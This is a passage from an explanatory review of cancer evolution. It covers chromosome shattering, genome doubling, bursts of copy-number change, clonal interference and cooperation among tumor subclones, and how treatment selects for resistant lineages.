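Chromothripsis can also be a passenger like any other mutation, so finding it in a tumor doesn't show that it helped the tumor grow. But some cases suggest that it did. In a chordoma, a cancer of the spine, Stephens and colleagues found 147 rearrangements linking parts of five chromosomes. The event seems to have removed one copy each of *CDKN2A* and *FBXW7* and broken a copy of *WRN*, all genes that help prevent cancer. The tumor had lost its other copy of *CDKN2A* through a separate deletion.

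In a lung cancer cell line, 15 fragments of chromosome 8 had joined into a small separate chromosome containing *MYC*, a gene that promotes growth. Cells had 50 to 200 copies of these fragments. Stephens and colleagues think the shattering created the first small chromosome and that selection then favored cells with more copies. Such chromosomes may begin as small circles of DNA, four of which Zhang and colleagues found in the two daughter cells with the shattered chromosome 3. A burst can therefore lead to variation in copy number that selection acts on long afterward.

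### Doubling the whole genome

*Whole-genome doubling* takes a normal cell from 46 chromosomes to 92. It can happen when a cell copies its chromosomes and separates them but then fails to split in two. According to *Quantifying chromosomal instability from intratumoral karyotype diversity using agent-based modeling*, it can also happen when a cell copies its DNA again without dividing, or when two cells fuse.

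p53 tends to stop a cell with a doubled genome from dividing again, as it does a cell with a lagging chromosome. Losing *TP53* makes it easier for the cell to keep dividing, which may be why *TP53* loss and genome doubling often occur together. *A tumor profiling resource for ovarian cancer* notes this association in a common type of colorectal cancer.

Genome doubling can protect a lineage from harmful mutations by providing spare copies of genes. Cancer cells reproduce clonally, so they can't easily get rid of these mutations, and many tumors have also lost one copy of large parts of the genome. Suppose a cell has only one copy of each of 1,000 essential genes in these regions, and each copy has a 0.1% chance of being disabled over some period. The chance that at least one gene stops working is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If the genome doubles first, both copies of a gene have to fail,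 which has a one-in-a-million chance for each gene. The chance of losing any of the 1,000 falls to about 0.1%.

This protection applies only to later mutations, because doubling copies the harmful ones already there. It also works only if one good copy of a gene is enough.

Doubled cells then tend to lose chromosomes, because they make more errors when they divide and a cell with four copies of a chromosome can usually survive without one. Many cancers have about three copies of each chromosome, or roughly 69 chromosomes, and simulated tumors in the same modeling study also tended toward this number. The simulations gave mixed results on whether doubling is an advantage. It reduced the harm from chromosome errors when fitness depended on how many genes each chromosome carried, but gave highly unstable tumors no advantage when fitness depended on driver genes.

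Whole-genome doubling occurs in about 30 to 40% of human cancers and is a sign of poor prognosis, according to *Translating whole‐genome doubling into precision medicine in cancer* (Lee, Lim and Bhin, 2026). In AACR's *SABCS 2023*, the cancer researcher Charles Swanton puts the share at about 70% in triple-negative breast cancer, which lacks the three receptors that doctors most often target.

*Cyclin E2 Promotes Whole Genome Doubling in Breast Cancer* found that breast cancer patients whose tumors had doubled genomes had significantly worse overall survival. The ovarian cancer study also linked doubling to faster progression in newly diagnosed patients. These are associations, and tumors with doubled genomes often also have *TP53* mutations and unstable chromosomes, so doubling may be partly a marker of other dangerous changes.

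### Repeated doubling in ovarian cancer

Genome doubling can happen early, on the trunk of a tumor's family tree, but in high-grade serous ovarian cancer, the most common and deadliest form of ovarian cancer, it often happens on the branches too. *Distinct evolutionary trajectories of primary high-grade serous ovarian cancers* compared 31 samples from six patients and found doubling in only some of the samples from the same patient.

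A much larger study by McPherson and colleagues (2025) sequenced 30,260 individual tumor cells from 41 patients and found that genome doubling was still going on in nearly all of the patients' tumors. According to Memorial Sloan Kettering's *New Insights Into Ovarian Cancer*, the researchers placed each doubling on the tumor's family tree, some on the trunk and others on branches. The same tumor could have several doublings.

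In these tumors, genome doubling was associated with more errors in chromosome separation and more micronuclei. Chromosomes can shatter inside micronuclei, so one burst may make another more likely.

The study also shows why a single doubling on the trunk doesn't necessarily mean that doubling is rare. Cells may double their genomes often, but the doubled cells rarely leave many descendants. A sample taken after one doubled lineage had taken over would show only that doubling, with no trace of the ones that failed.

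### Bursts and stability in breast cancer

The claim that tumors usually evolve in bursts comes largely from studies of single breast cancer cells. *Cancer genomics* describes an early study of 100 cells from two triple-negative tumors, which found groups of cells with very similar copy-number profiles and few intermediates.

*Punctuated copy number evolution and clonal stasis in triple-negative breast cancer* (Gao, Davis and colleagues, 2016) extended this to 1,000 cells from 12 patients. Each tumor had one to three major subclones. These shared many alterations, and cells within a subclone had nearly the same copy-number profile. The researchers concluded from family trees and mathematical models that most copy-number alterations arose in short bursts at the very beginning, and that the subclones then expanded with little further change. But some alterations were found only in certain subclones,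 which suggests that copy-number change didn't stop completely.

*Research advances and new challenges in overcoming triple-negative breast cancer* treats this result as support for the Big Bang model, but that model doesn't require any sudden change to the genome.

The same laboratory later revised its conclusion. *Breast tumours maintain a reservoir of subclonal diversity during expansion* (Minussi et al., 2021) analyzed 16,178 cells from eight triple-negative tumors and four cell lines. It found 7 to 22 subclones in each, grouped into three to five larger families. The tumors seem to have lost *TP53* first, then lost parts of several chromosomes and doubled their genomes. A period of instability followed, and copy-number change continued as the tumors grew. Nicholas Navin, who led the work, says in MD Anderson's *New sequencing approach finds triple-negative breast cancers continue accumulating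 genetic changes* (2021) that alterations accumulated quickly at first, then at a slower basal rate.

Sample size probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. The 2016 study averaged 83 cells per tumor. Recognizing a subclone takes roughly three of its cells at minimum, and if the subclone makes up 1% of a tumor, a sample of 83 has only about a 5% chance of including that many. The 2021 study averaged about 1,350 cells per tumor or cell line, so its samples would typically include 13 or 14 cells from such a subclone. The 2021 study's method could also detect smaller differences in copy number.

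The cell lines gave more direct evidence of continuing change. When the researchers grew new populations from single cells, the descendants soon had different copy-number profiles. Since each population started from one cell, these differences must have arisen in the laboratory. These cells can therefore remain unstable long after any initial burst, though the experiment doesn't show how fast tumors change in patients.

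### A burst of mutation or a burst of selection?

In a burst of mutation, a lineage gains many genetic changes within a few cell divisions. This is easy to confuse with a burst of selection, in which a lineage spreads quickly, however long its changes took to accumulate. As the lineage spreads, it replaces the intermediate cells that carried only some of those changes, which removes the evidence that they arose gradually.

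Suppose a lineage gains one copy-number alteration every two years for 20 years, and then a cell with all ten founds a lineage that replaces the rest of the tumor, including the cells with only three or seven of the alterations. A biopsy will show ten alterations in every cell and no intermediates, just as it would if all ten had arisen in one division.

| Evidence | Burst of mutation | Gradual change, then a sweep |
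|---|---|---|
| Long trunk with no forks | Expected | Expected |
| Dozens of breaks on one chromosome, with only two copy numbers | Expected after shattering | Very unlikely |
| Estimated times of different chromosome gains | Close together | Usually spread out |
| Copy-number change slows after the trunk while point mutations continue | Expected if the instability ends | Not explained by the sweep |

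Chromothripsis meets the strictest of these tests because the chromosome's structure is itself evidence of a single event. Most copy-number alterations are simple gains and losses, whose structure provides no such evidence.

The timing of gains is more widely available but less precise. Gerstung and colleagues dated several gains to about the same time in many tumors, but those gains could have been several years apart. A healthy colon cell acquires 44 mutations a year, so a chromosome arm with 2% of the genome acquires about one. At that rate, two such arms duplicated five years apart would differ by only four or five mutations, which is about the chance variation in a count of 20. Gains that appear synchronized are therefore consistent with a burst, but also with gains spread over a few years.

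Comparing copy-number alterations with point mutations helps to separate the explanations. *Single-cell sequencing and tumorigenesis* describes a study by Wang and colleagues of two breast cancers in which most copy-number alterations were widely shared between cells, while point mutations seemed to have accumulated gradually. A sweep would put both kinds of change on the trunk, and both should then continue on the branches at their usual rates. If copy-number change slows down while point mutations continue, either the chromosomes have become more stable or selection is removing cells with further alterations. This contrast is better evidence than a long trunk that the pace of copy-number change varied, but it can't show that the early alterations arose in a single cell division. Work by Minussi and colleagues also suggests that the slowdown is less complete than it first seemed.

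*Punctuational evolution is pervasive in distal site metastatic colonization* uses a formal test borrowed from research on species. It models how much a cell has changed since the root of the tree as

*LD* = *β* × *DE* + *g*,

where *LD* is the total branch length from the root to the cell, *DE* is the number of times the lineage split along the way, and *g* is gradual change. If change is purely gradual, *β* should be zero, because the number of splits makes no difference. If each split brings extra change, *β* should be above zero. With *β* = 5 and *g* = 40, for example, a cell whose lineage split four times would have 60 changes and one whose lineage split ten times would have 90.

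The study found a positive *β* in 18 of 26 lineages. In 8 of the 18, however, the result may be an artifact, because researchers can detect more of the changes along a path where they have sampled more branches, which makes paths with many splits look longer. That leaves 10 of 26 lineages with a positive *β* and no such problem, which hardly supports the word "pervasive" in the title. The test also measures whether change is concentrated around splits in the tree, not whether many changes occurred in one cell division.

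There is very strong evidence that bursts of mutation happen, but much weaker evidence that they produce most of the copy-number alterations in a typical tumor. In breast cancer, the best current account is that an unstable period is followed by slower change.

### Do large jumps contradict Nowell?

Stephens and colleagues presented chromothripsis as a challenge to the prevailing view that cancers develop through many small changes over years or decades. But Nowell's theory allowed for steps as large as a doubling of the whole chromosome set. A cell with a shattered chromosome fits his theory as another variant that usually dies out but occasionally spreads.

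The 2026 review *Beyond Darwin* likewise argues that Darwinian selection still applies, even though such events concentrate new variation into short intervals. These events can occur at any stage, including when a cancer returns after treatment.

Large jumps mainly make Nowell's steps bigger and their timing less regular. The chordoma gained at least three potentially useful changes at once, though it still needed a separate deletion to lose *CDKN2A* completely. If a cell needed six changes and waited ten years on average for each, getting three of them together could shorten the total from 60 years to 40. The saving could shrink or disappear if the right kind of shattering took longer than ten years to occur. Stephens and colleagues expect that tumors which begin this way will usually develop faster, which would give doctors less time to find them early.

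## Do subclones compete with or help one another?

Subclones compete for space and nutrients, and when several have different driver mutations, each slows the others' spread. Some also release substances that help their neighbors grow or invade other tissue, although nearly all the evidence for this comes from cell cultures and mice.

### Too many drivers at once

A driver can sweep through a population undisturbed only if it finishes before the next successful driver starts to spread. Desai and Fisher worked out when this happens in asexual populations in their 2007 paper, *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection*.

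A population of *N* cells gains *NU* new drivers per generation, where *U* is the chance that a cell acquires one. In their model, a new lineage with an advantage of *s* survives its risky first generations with a probability of about *s*. (The 2*s* rule described earlier assumes less variation in the number of offspring.) A driver that will survive therefore appears about once every 1/(*NUs*) generations. It then needs about ln(*Ns*)/*s* generations to reach a large share of the population. Sweeps follow one another only if the second time is much shorter than the first, which means that

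*N* · *U* · ln(*N* · *s*) must be far below 1.

With *s* = 0.05 and an assumed *U* of one in ten million, the result depends heavily on the number of cells:

| Cells | Generations between successful drivers | Generations for one to spread | *N* · *U* · ln(*N* · *s*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 124 | 0.006 |
| 1 million | 200 | 216 | 1.1 |
| 1 billion | 0.2 | 355 | about 1,800 |

In a population of a billion cells, about 1,800 successful driver mutations would appear in the time it takes one to spread. Cancer cells don't exchange genes, so drivers in separate lineages can't all take over, and most eventually disappear.

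A driver can lose to a stronger driver that arises later in another lineage. It can also lose when a rival lineage, while still rare, acquires a second driver and overtakes it with the combined advantage of both drivers. Desai and Fisher reserve the term *clonal interference* for the first case, but its older, broader meaning covers both.

Interference greatly slows adaptation. In the billion-cell example, Desai and Fisher's approximate formula gives one new driver per lineage about every 100 generations, whereas without interference there would be five per generation. With interference, having ten times as many cells would speed up adaptation by only 13%.

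Researchers have observed the process directly in microbes. *Whole Genome, Whole Population Sequencing Reveals That Loss of Signaling Networks* tracked mutations in three yeast experiments. Of the mutations it identified, 63% peaked and then became less common, and more than half of those had disappeared by the end of the experiments.

Desai and Fisher assume a well-mixed population of constant size, in which every driver gives the same advantage. A tumor, by contrast, has to grow to a billion cells. If no cells died, it would reach that size in 30 generations, long before a driver with a 5% advantage could take over. A successful driver is also likely to appear only long after the tumor has passed the smaller sizes at which a driver could take over without rivals.

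The estimate also depends on where cells divide. If only the outermost layer of a billion-cell tumor divides, about 4.8 million cells compete, and the formula gives 6 competing drivers instead of 1,800. But a fitter lineage can then spread only along its borders, which takes longer than the formula assumes and gives rivals more time to appear. Interference is therefore likely in a large solid tumor, although 1,800 is not a realistic estimate.

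Interference also makes selection harder to detect. *Fierce Selection and Interference in B-Cell Repertoire Response to Chronic HIV-1*, a study of antibody-producing immune cells, explains that beneficial mutations behave more like neutral ones when many compete. A tumor with many competing drivers may therefore look more neutral than it is.

### Harmful mutations that spread with a driver

Passenger mutations can spread with a driver in a sweep, which geneticists call *hitchhiking*. Some of these passengers are slightly harmful, but each has little effect alone. Suppose a driver with a 5% advantage arises in a cell with ten mutations that each reduce fitness by 0.2%. The lineage still has a net advantage of 3%, so it can take over. If it does, every cell in the population will have all ten harmful mutations.

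The passengers also reduce the lineage's chance of surviving its first generations by about 40%, and in a billion cells they slow the driver's spread from 355 generations to about 570.

A higher mutation rate may therefore do a large tumor more harm than good. In Desai and Fisher's formula, mutating ten times as fast makes a billion-cell population accumulate drivers only about 1.5 times as fast, because most of the extra drivers arise in lineages that will be outcompeted anyway. Harmful mutations would arise ten times as often, but the main model leaves them out, so it doesn't show when their harm outweighs the benefit of the extra drivers.

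### Two subclones that needed each other

Cancer cells can't combine driver mutations from separate lineages, but neighboring cells may share the benefits. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, with David Axelrod and Kenneth Pienta, proposed in 2006 that tumor cells could cooperate in this way. If a cell needs two growth factors to multiply, and one subclone makes the first while another makes the second, the two subclones could multiply together even though neither could alone. A tumor might then grow before any one cell had acquired all the drivers it would otherwise need.

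Allison Cleary and colleagues described such a pair in mice in *Tumour cell heterogeneity maintained by cooperating subclones in Wnt-driven mammary cancers* (2014). The mice had an added gene for Wnt1, a protein that stimulates nearby cells to grow. Their breast tumors contained luminal cells, which made Wnt1, and basal cells, which responded to it. Researchers had generally assumed that both types came from one cancerous ancestor. In some tumors, both had the same mutation in *Hras*, a growth gene, which showed that they did. In others, only the basal cells had an *Hras* mutation, so the two types were genetically distinct subclones.

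Cleary (2015) reports that neither subclone produced tumors when transplanted alone into healthy mice, but an equal mixture of the two did so readily.

The researchers then used mice in which they could switch off the added *Wnt1* gene. They transplanted tumors into new hosts and stopped the tumor cells' Wnt1 production. In ordinary hosts, the tumors disappeared. In hosts whose own breast cells made Wnt1, the tumors shrank only partly and then grew back quickly. The regrown tumors contained basal cells from the original tumor and luminal cells from the host. In many, host cells had completely replaced the original luminal subclone.

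Even without a substitute source of Wnt1, the original subclones often caused relapse. Some restored the cooperation, while others switched to what the 2014 paper calls a "defector strategy", reactivating the Wnt growth signals without cooperating.

### A minority that drove the whole tumor

A subclone can also speed up a tumor's growth without being the fittest. In *Non-cell autonomous tumor-growth driving supports sub-clonal heterogeneity*, Marusyk, Tabassum and colleagues (2014) used a human breast cancer cell line that forms small, nearly static tumors in mice because its cells divide actively but die almost as fast. The researchers made 18 versions of the line, each engineered to overproduce a different secreted protein, and mixed each version with unaltered cells at a ratio of 1 to 18.

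Three of the proteins show why a subclone's success and the tumor's growth are different things:

| Protein | Increase in the subclone's share | Effect on the tumor |
|---|---|---|
| LOXL3 | about 10-fold | No faster growth |
| CCL5 | about 8-fold | Faster growth, because the CCL5 cells multiplied |
| IL11 | about 4-fold | Faster growth, because both the IL11 cells and the unaltered cells multiplied |

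IL11 seems to work by changing the cancer cells' surroundings. Raising or lowering the number of IL11 receptors on those cells made no difference, but tumors with IL11 cells had more blood vessels and more fibroblasts, the cells that build connective tissue.

When the team mixed all 18 subclones, the tumors grew even faster, but leaving out the IL11 cells prevented this. Most subclones expanded less in the mixture than they had against unaltered cells alone. This was also true in the slower-growing mixtures without IL11, so faster tumor growth can't fully explain it. Marusyk and colleagues interpret the reduced expansion as direct evidence of clonal interference in tumors.

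They also put IL11 cells in competition with the fast-spreading LOXL3 cells. When the IL11 cells started outnumbered 18 to 1, the tumors grew quickly at first. But the LOXL3 cells almost eliminated the IL11 cells, and by the end the tumors were mostly fluid. Tumors that started with equal numbers of each stayed solid. Selection can therefore remove the subclone that a tumor depends on, even if the tumor then collapses.

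The researchers' mathematical model predicts that IL11 cells help keep a tumor diverse, because they speed up slower subclones as well as faster ones. In *Non-cell-autonomous effects yield lower clonal diversity in expanding tumors*, Roche, Tissot and Thomas (2017) concluded from simulations that such shared benefits instead reduce diversity, and argued that earlier models had considered too few clones.

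The experiment is limited because the researchers engineered the subclones and mixed them thoroughly at the start. In a patient, the first cell to make more IL11 would soon be surrounded by its own descendants, which might get most of the benefit.

### Why non-producers don't always win

A growth factor that spreads between cells is a *public good* because cells can benefit from it without producing it. If producing it puts a cell at a disadvantage, one would expect non-producers to outgrow and replace producers. This may leave the whole population worse off, as happened when the IL11 cells disappeared.

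*Heterogeneity for IGF-II production maintained by public goods dynamics* (Archetti, Ferraro and Christofori, 2015) tested this with pancreatic tumor cells from mice. Some of the cells made the growth factor IGF-II, while others lacked the gene for it. Without added IGF-II, the non-producers grew more slowly on their own. But they grew faster than the producers in fluid taken from cultures of producers, which suggests that making IGF-II slows a cell's growth.

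The researchers then grew the two types together in different amounts of serum, a fluid that supplies nutrients and growth factors. With plenty of serum, the cells had little need for IGF-II from the producers, and the producers declined rapidly. With little serum, the producers' share rose. At intermediate levels the two types coexisted, although producers could die out if they started out rare.

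A simple model explains the coexistence. Suppose that cells interact in random groups of five, that one producer makes enough for the whole group, and that production costs a tenth of the benefit. If the full benefit is 1, a producer always gains 0.9. A non-producer gains 1, unless the other four cells are also non-producers, in which case it gains nothing. If producers make up a share *p* of all cells, the chance of that is (1 − *p*)^4. The two types do equally well when

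(1 − *p*)^4 = 0.1, so *p* = 1 − 0.1^(1/4) ≈ 0.44.

| Producers' share | Producer's gain | Non-producer's average gain | Change in producers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.59 | Rises |
| 44% | 0.90 | 0.90 | None |
| 70% | 0.90 | 0.99 | Falls |

Producers do better when they are rare because a cell that makes its own supply doesn't depend on having a producer nearby. When producers are common, almost every group already has one, so an additional producer uses resources without gaining any benefit.

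Producers and non-producers can coexist only because the benefit is not proportional to the number of producers. If each producer added the same amount however many others there were, one type would do better whatever the share of producers, and it would always replace the other.

If the model is changed slightly so that a group needs two producers to benefit, rare producers can die out because a lone producer loses fitness and gets nothing in return. Producers disappear if their share starts below about 3%, but if it starts above that, they settle at about two-thirds.

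Producers also become rarer when the growth factor reaches more cells. If one producer can supply 20 cells instead of five, producers settle at only 11%. When Archetti and colleagues simulated a sheet of cells, they also found that the further the growth factor spread, the fewer producers remained and the slower the population grew.

The real cultures grew fastest with an intermediate share of producers, as the theory predicts. But *Neighborhood size-effects shape growing population dynamics in evolutionary public goods games*, which fitted another model to the same data, notes that the experiments didn't measure how many cells shared the growth factor. The theory is therefore better at explaining this pattern than at predicting a specific percentage of producers.

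Coexistence is only one possibility. Archetti's *Evolutionary game theory of growth factor production* found five types of outcome. In *Collapse of Intra-Tumor Cooperation Induced by Engineered Defector Cells*, Archetti (2021) tested engineered non-producers in cultures of four cancer types and showed that they can spread among producers and slow overall growth.

Recent work has extended the idea to nutrients. *Strength through diversity* (Kuiken, Witsen and colleagues, 2025) reviews a 2025 study by Guzelsoy and colleagues in which some cancer cells released enzymes that free amino acids from protein fragments. Neighboring cells that didn't release the enzymes could also use the amino acids, which matters most where amino acids are scarce.

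The review also describes work by Peinado and colleagues on small cell lung cancer. Some cells in these tumors are electrically active, which makes them more malignant but uses a lot of energy. Other cancer cells supply them with fuel, and Kuiken and colleagues suggest that this dependence prevents either type from taking over.

### Measuring the game

The producer model is an example of *evolutionary game theory*, in which a cell's growth depends on which other cells surround it. A "game" here is a table of growth rates, and the cells make no choices. Early cancer models assumed values for these rates. According to *The Contribution of Evolutionary Game Theory to Understanding and Treating Cancer*, Kaznatcheev and colleagues developed a way to estimate them from experiments.

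Their 2019 study used two types of lung cancer cell, one sensitive and one resistant to the drug alectinib. They grew mixtures of the two in four conditions, with or without the drug and with or without fibroblasts. They measured how each type grew in different mixtures and used this to estimate how it would grow among cells of its own type and among cells of the other.

For example, suppose sensitive cells grow 2% a day faster than resistant cells when nearly all their neighbors are resistant, and resistant cells grow 3% a day faster when nearly all their neighbors are sensitive. Each type grows faster than the other when it is rare, so the mixture settles at 2/(2 + 3), or 40% sensitive cells. If resistant cells grow faster in every mixture, they replace the sensitive cells.

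Kaznatcheev and colleagues found that both alectinib and fibroblasts could change the type of game, not just the growth rates. The same two subclones may therefore compete differently in different parts of a tumor, or before and after treatment.

The measured game depends partly on the model used to analyze the data. Kaznatcheev's equations track only the proportions of the two cell types. *Which evolutionary game-theoretic model best captures NSCLC dynamics?*, a reanalysis published in June 2026, found the best fit with a model in which each type's growth also slows as the numbers of both types increase. In that model, the drug's effect depends on the ratio of sensitive to resistant cells, and the drug strengthens competition between the two types relative to competition within each type.

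Results from a dish also may not hold in animals. *Density dependence and evolvability limit adaptive therapy in non-small cell lung cancer*, a mouse study from August 2026, found no benefit from a treatment schedule meant to exploit such competition.

### Help with spreading

Marusyk and colleagues unexpectedly found that mixing subclones could also make a tumor spread. None of the tumors with a single engineered subclone formed metastases, but when all 18 were present, 7 of 12 mice had cancer in their lymph nodes. When the team then combined just the IL11 cells with cells that overproduced FIGF, a protein that promotes the growth of blood and lymph vessels, all four mice developed metastases.

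In a 2019 follow-up by Janiszewska and colleagues, small IL11 and FIGF subclones promoted metastases that also contained neutral subclones, which had no such effect themselves, according to *Subclonal heterogeneity and evolution in breast cancer*. Kuiken and colleagues add that IL11 acted partly through neutrophils, a type of immune cell, which helped make other tissue more hospitable to the cancer. A subclone can therefore reach another organ because of other subclones rather than its own mutations.

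A subclone can help another form metastases without being part of them. *Transient commensal clonal interactions can drive tumor metastasis* studied subclones from an ovarian cancer cell line, one of which formed solid metastases in the abdomen with temporary help from others. This help came partly through a secreted protein called amphiregulin, and blocking it reduced the metastases but did not eliminate them. The helper subclones were absent from the solid metastases, so sequencing those growths would not have revealed their role.

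### Was the help favored by selection?

A subclone may help its neighbors by accident. If a cell attracts blood vessels because it needs oxygen, nearby cells get oxygen too. Biologists call this *by-product mutualism* when both sides benefit, and *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* considers it as one of several explanations for cooperation. To show that selection favored the help itself, researchers would need evidence that helpers leave more descendants because their neighbors benefit.

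Cells can clearly benefit one another by accident. In *Synergistic inter-clonal cooperation involving crosstalk, co-option and co-dependency can enhance the invasiveness*, breast and lung cancer cell lines could make each other more invasive when combined. These lines came from different patients, so their cells had never evolved together. The ovarian case was *commensal*, meaning one side benefited while the other gained nothing.

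The IL11 experiment doesn't show selection for helping either. The researchers added the trait themselves, and the IL11 cells lost to faster-growing competitors even though the tumor needed them. In the IGF-II cultures, selection did maintain production, but producers also used their own growth factor. That private benefit can explain why they persisted, without any advantage from helping others.

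Cleary's mice provide better evidence that selection can preserve a mixture. The *Hras* mutations arose spontaneously, both subclones persisted, and neither could form a tumor alone. Even so, the luminal cells may not have evolved to help, because the researchers had supplied the *Wnt1* gene, and luminal cells from another mouse engineered to make Wnt1 could replace the original subclone.

Selection for helping is most plausible when it mainly benefits relatives that share the helpful trait. *First steps in experimental cancer evolution* explains that even help that lowers the helper's own fitness can then evolve, through *kin selection*. Solid tumors often meet this condition because related cells tend to stay together. This clustering also makes cooperation between subclones harder, because fewer of their cells are in contact.

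How far the help reaches depends on the substance. Kuiken and colleagues cite a mouse study in which an immune signal spread up to 0.8 millimeters. In another study, however, the secreted protein CCL7 stayed so close to its source that normal neighboring cells couldn't compensate for cells that lacked it.

### Evidence from patients

In a childhood brain tumor, Vinci and colleagues (2018) found a subclone that made up less than 1% of the cells and had a mutation in *KMT5B*, a gene that affects how DNA is packaged. Kuiken and colleagues report that in cultures of patients' cells from such tumors, the mutant cells made other cancer cells more invasive. This shows that a naturally occurring human subclone can affect its neighbors, but not that it did so in the patient.

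A subclone that small is also easy to miss. In a pure sample with normal copy number, a mutation in 1% of the cells gives only about three mutant reads, barely enough to detect it, at a depth of 600.

Researchers can look for possible cooperation by measuring gene expression in individual cells. If one group of cells makes a signal and another makes its receptor, the two may be communicating. Lu and colleagues used this method in the bowel polyp study described earlier. They predicted several such interactions between cell populations in early growths, and fewer once a single lineage had taken over. But gene activity only roughly indicates how much protein a cell releases, and a matching signal and receptor don't show that either subclone grows faster because of the other.

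A metastasis with several subclones is weak evidence too. The subclones may have traveled together by chance, or arrived separately.

Researchers test for cooperation directly by comparing how subclones behave alone and together, or by removing one and observing the rest. They can do this in mice and cultures, but usually not in patients. Kuiken and colleagues therefore see a major gap in research on the extent and importance of cooperation in patients.

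## What does treatment do to a mixed tumor?

Treatment kills the cells sensitive to it and leaves the resistant ones to multiply. Resistant cells are often present before the first dose. Treatment is also the clearest test of the clonal evolution theory. In an untreated tumor, researchers usually have to infer selection from samples taken at a single time. When a patient starts a drug, researchers know the day the cells' relative fitness changed and can compare samples from before and after.

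### Resistance before the first dose

Suppose a tumor grows from one cell to a billion, and a mutation that makes a cell resistant to a certain drug arises once in every 100 million divisions. If no cells die, this growth takes about a billion divisions, so the expected number of resistant lineages is

10⁹ × 10⁻⁸ = 10.

The actual number varies by chance, but the probability of having none is e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. A tumor of ten million cells, by contrast, has about a 90% chance of having none.

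The calculation assumes that one mutation is enough for resistance, that the mutation rate stays constant, and that resistance doesn't affect growth before treatment. Cell death has little effect on the result. With 99 deaths for every 100 divisions, the tumor needs 100 billion divisions, which produce about 1,000 resistant lineages, but only 1% of these survive in the long run, which again leaves ten.

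The third assumption matters more, because resistant cells that grow slowly without the drug form smaller lineages, which are more likely to die out by chance. *Fitness Conferred by BCR-ABL Kinase Domain Mutations*, which modeled chronic myeloid leukemia, predicted that this effect would make one resistance mutation, T315I, much more common at diagnosis than the others.

The ten lineages would be tiny. The first would typically arise when the tumor had 100 million cells, so it would contain about ten cells by the time the tumor had a billion. Ten cells need about 27 doublings to become a billion, which takes more than four years even if they double every 60 days. Cancers often return much sooner, so their resistant lineages are probably larger than this or grow faster once treatment begins.

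Resistance could also arise in response to the drug. *Cancer Evolution*, a review of mathematical models, describes a classic test that Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück devised in 1943 to find out whether bacteria became resistant to a virus before or after exposure to it. They grew many separate cultures and exposed each to the virus. A few cultures had very large numbers of resistant colonies, because a mutation had arisen early and the mutant had multiplied before the virus was added. If the virus had caused the resistance, the number of resistant colonies would have varied little between cultures. Researchers can't grow the same patient's tumor many times, so they look for resistant cells in samples taken before treatment.

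### Competitive release

When the death of sensitive cells lets resistant ones multiply faster, researchers call it *competitive release*. Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*, describe it with an equation from ecology. In simplified form, the growth rate of the resistant cells is

*r* × [1 − (*R* + *αS*)/*K*],

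where *R* and *S* are the numbers of resistant and sensitive cells, *K* is the number the tissue can support, and *r* is the growth rate when there is plenty of room. The coefficient *α* is how much one sensitive cell holds back the resistant cells, compared with one more resistant cell.

Suppose *K* is 10,000, *α* is 1, and the tumor has 100 resistant cells and 8,900 sensitive ones. The resistant cells grow at 10% of their maximum rate. If a drug kills all but 900 of the sensitive cells, that rate rises ninefold, to 90% of the maximum.

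A relapse doesn't show that the resistant cells grew faster once treatment killed their competitors, an effect called competitive release. Resistant cells that already had plenty of room would also take over after the others died, without growing any faster. To demonstrate competitive release, researchers need the resistant lineage's growth rate before and after treatment, but they seldom have these measurements for patients.

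### Before and after in patients

Doctors can sample leukemia repeatedly because its cells are in the blood and bone marrow. *Deciphering intratumor heterogeneity and temporal acquisition of driver events* describes a study of acute lymphoblastic leukemia in which copy-number alterations differed strikingly between diagnosis and relapse. When the researchers rechecked the samples from diagnosis, they found that the cells responsible for the relapse were already present as a subclone. In chronic lymphocytic leukemia, clonal evolution was more common in patients who had received chemotherapy than in untreated patients. This comparison is weaker evidence of treatment's effect, because patients who need chemotherapy tend to have more aggressive disease already.

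Some lung tumors depend on an overactive form of EGFR, a receptor that signals cells to grow. Drugs such as gefitinib and erlotinib block this receptor, but a mutation called T790M lets it keep working. According to *Multidimensional tumor heterogeneity and its role in therapeutic resistance*, a 2026 review, very sensitive assays can detect T790M in untreated tumors at allele frequencies of 0.01 to 1%. The mutation then becomes more common during treatment, and *Cancer Evolution and the Limits of Predictability in Precision Cancer Medicine* reports that it causes most of the resistance to these drugs.

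Researchers then developed drugs that also work against T790M, which reversed the selection for it. One of them, rociletinib, shrank 59% of T790M tumors. When it stopped working, 6 of 13 resistant tumors no longer had the mutation, and the cells that replaced the T790M lineage had been present before rociletinib treatment began. The mutation spread under one drug and declined under the next, which is expected from selection but would rarely happen by chance.

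*The evolutionary pattern of mutations in glioblastoma reveals therapy-mediated selection* used the 1/*f* test instead of following a known mutation. It compared tumors from 21 patients at diagnosis and first recurrence. Eighteen patients had received radiation and the drug temozolomide, and three had received only surgery. With the patients' mutations pooled, *R*² fell from 0.990 at diagnosis to 0.957 at recurrence, below the 0.98 threshold for neutrality. The fit worsened in 8 of the 10 patients with two usable samples.

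A shift from near-neutral growth to selection makes sense, since a resistance mutation can be a passenger until the drug arrives. But this is much weaker evidence than T790M:

- No individual tumor reached 0.98, even at diagnosis. Pooling can smooth out the irregularities that selection leaves in each one.
- The researchers sequenced only 409 genes and had no healthy tissue for comparison.
- They found fewer mutations at recurrence, which can worsen the fit by itself.
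- Half of the samples from the three untreated patients were too impure to use, so the study can't separate the effect of treatment from the effect of time.

Treatment can also cause new mutations. One patient's recurrent tumor had 142 variants that were absent at diagnosis, and most of its single-letter mutations were the kind that the chemotherapy drug temozolomide causes.

### Does one lineage return, or several?

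If ten lineages arise at regular intervals and grow at the same rate, the oldest should make up about a third of the relapsed tumor, the next about a sixth, and the youngest about 3%. A relapse from only one lineage therefore suggests that that lineage arose unusually early or grew faster than the others.

Two breast tumors treated with drugs against HER2, another growth receptor, seem to fit this description. *Clonal replacement and heterogeneity in breast tumors treated with neoadjuvant HER2-targeted therapy* reports that one resistant clone had replaced the rest of each tumor by the end of treatment. The researchers estimated that resistant cells made up between 0.02% and 12.5% of the tumors before treatment, whereas models of other cancers had predicted about one in a million. In one of the tumors, some mutations present in about 5% of the cancer cells before treatment were later present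 in all of them. But the clonal illusion applies here too, because a biopsy can miss a second resistant lineage elsewhere in the tumor.

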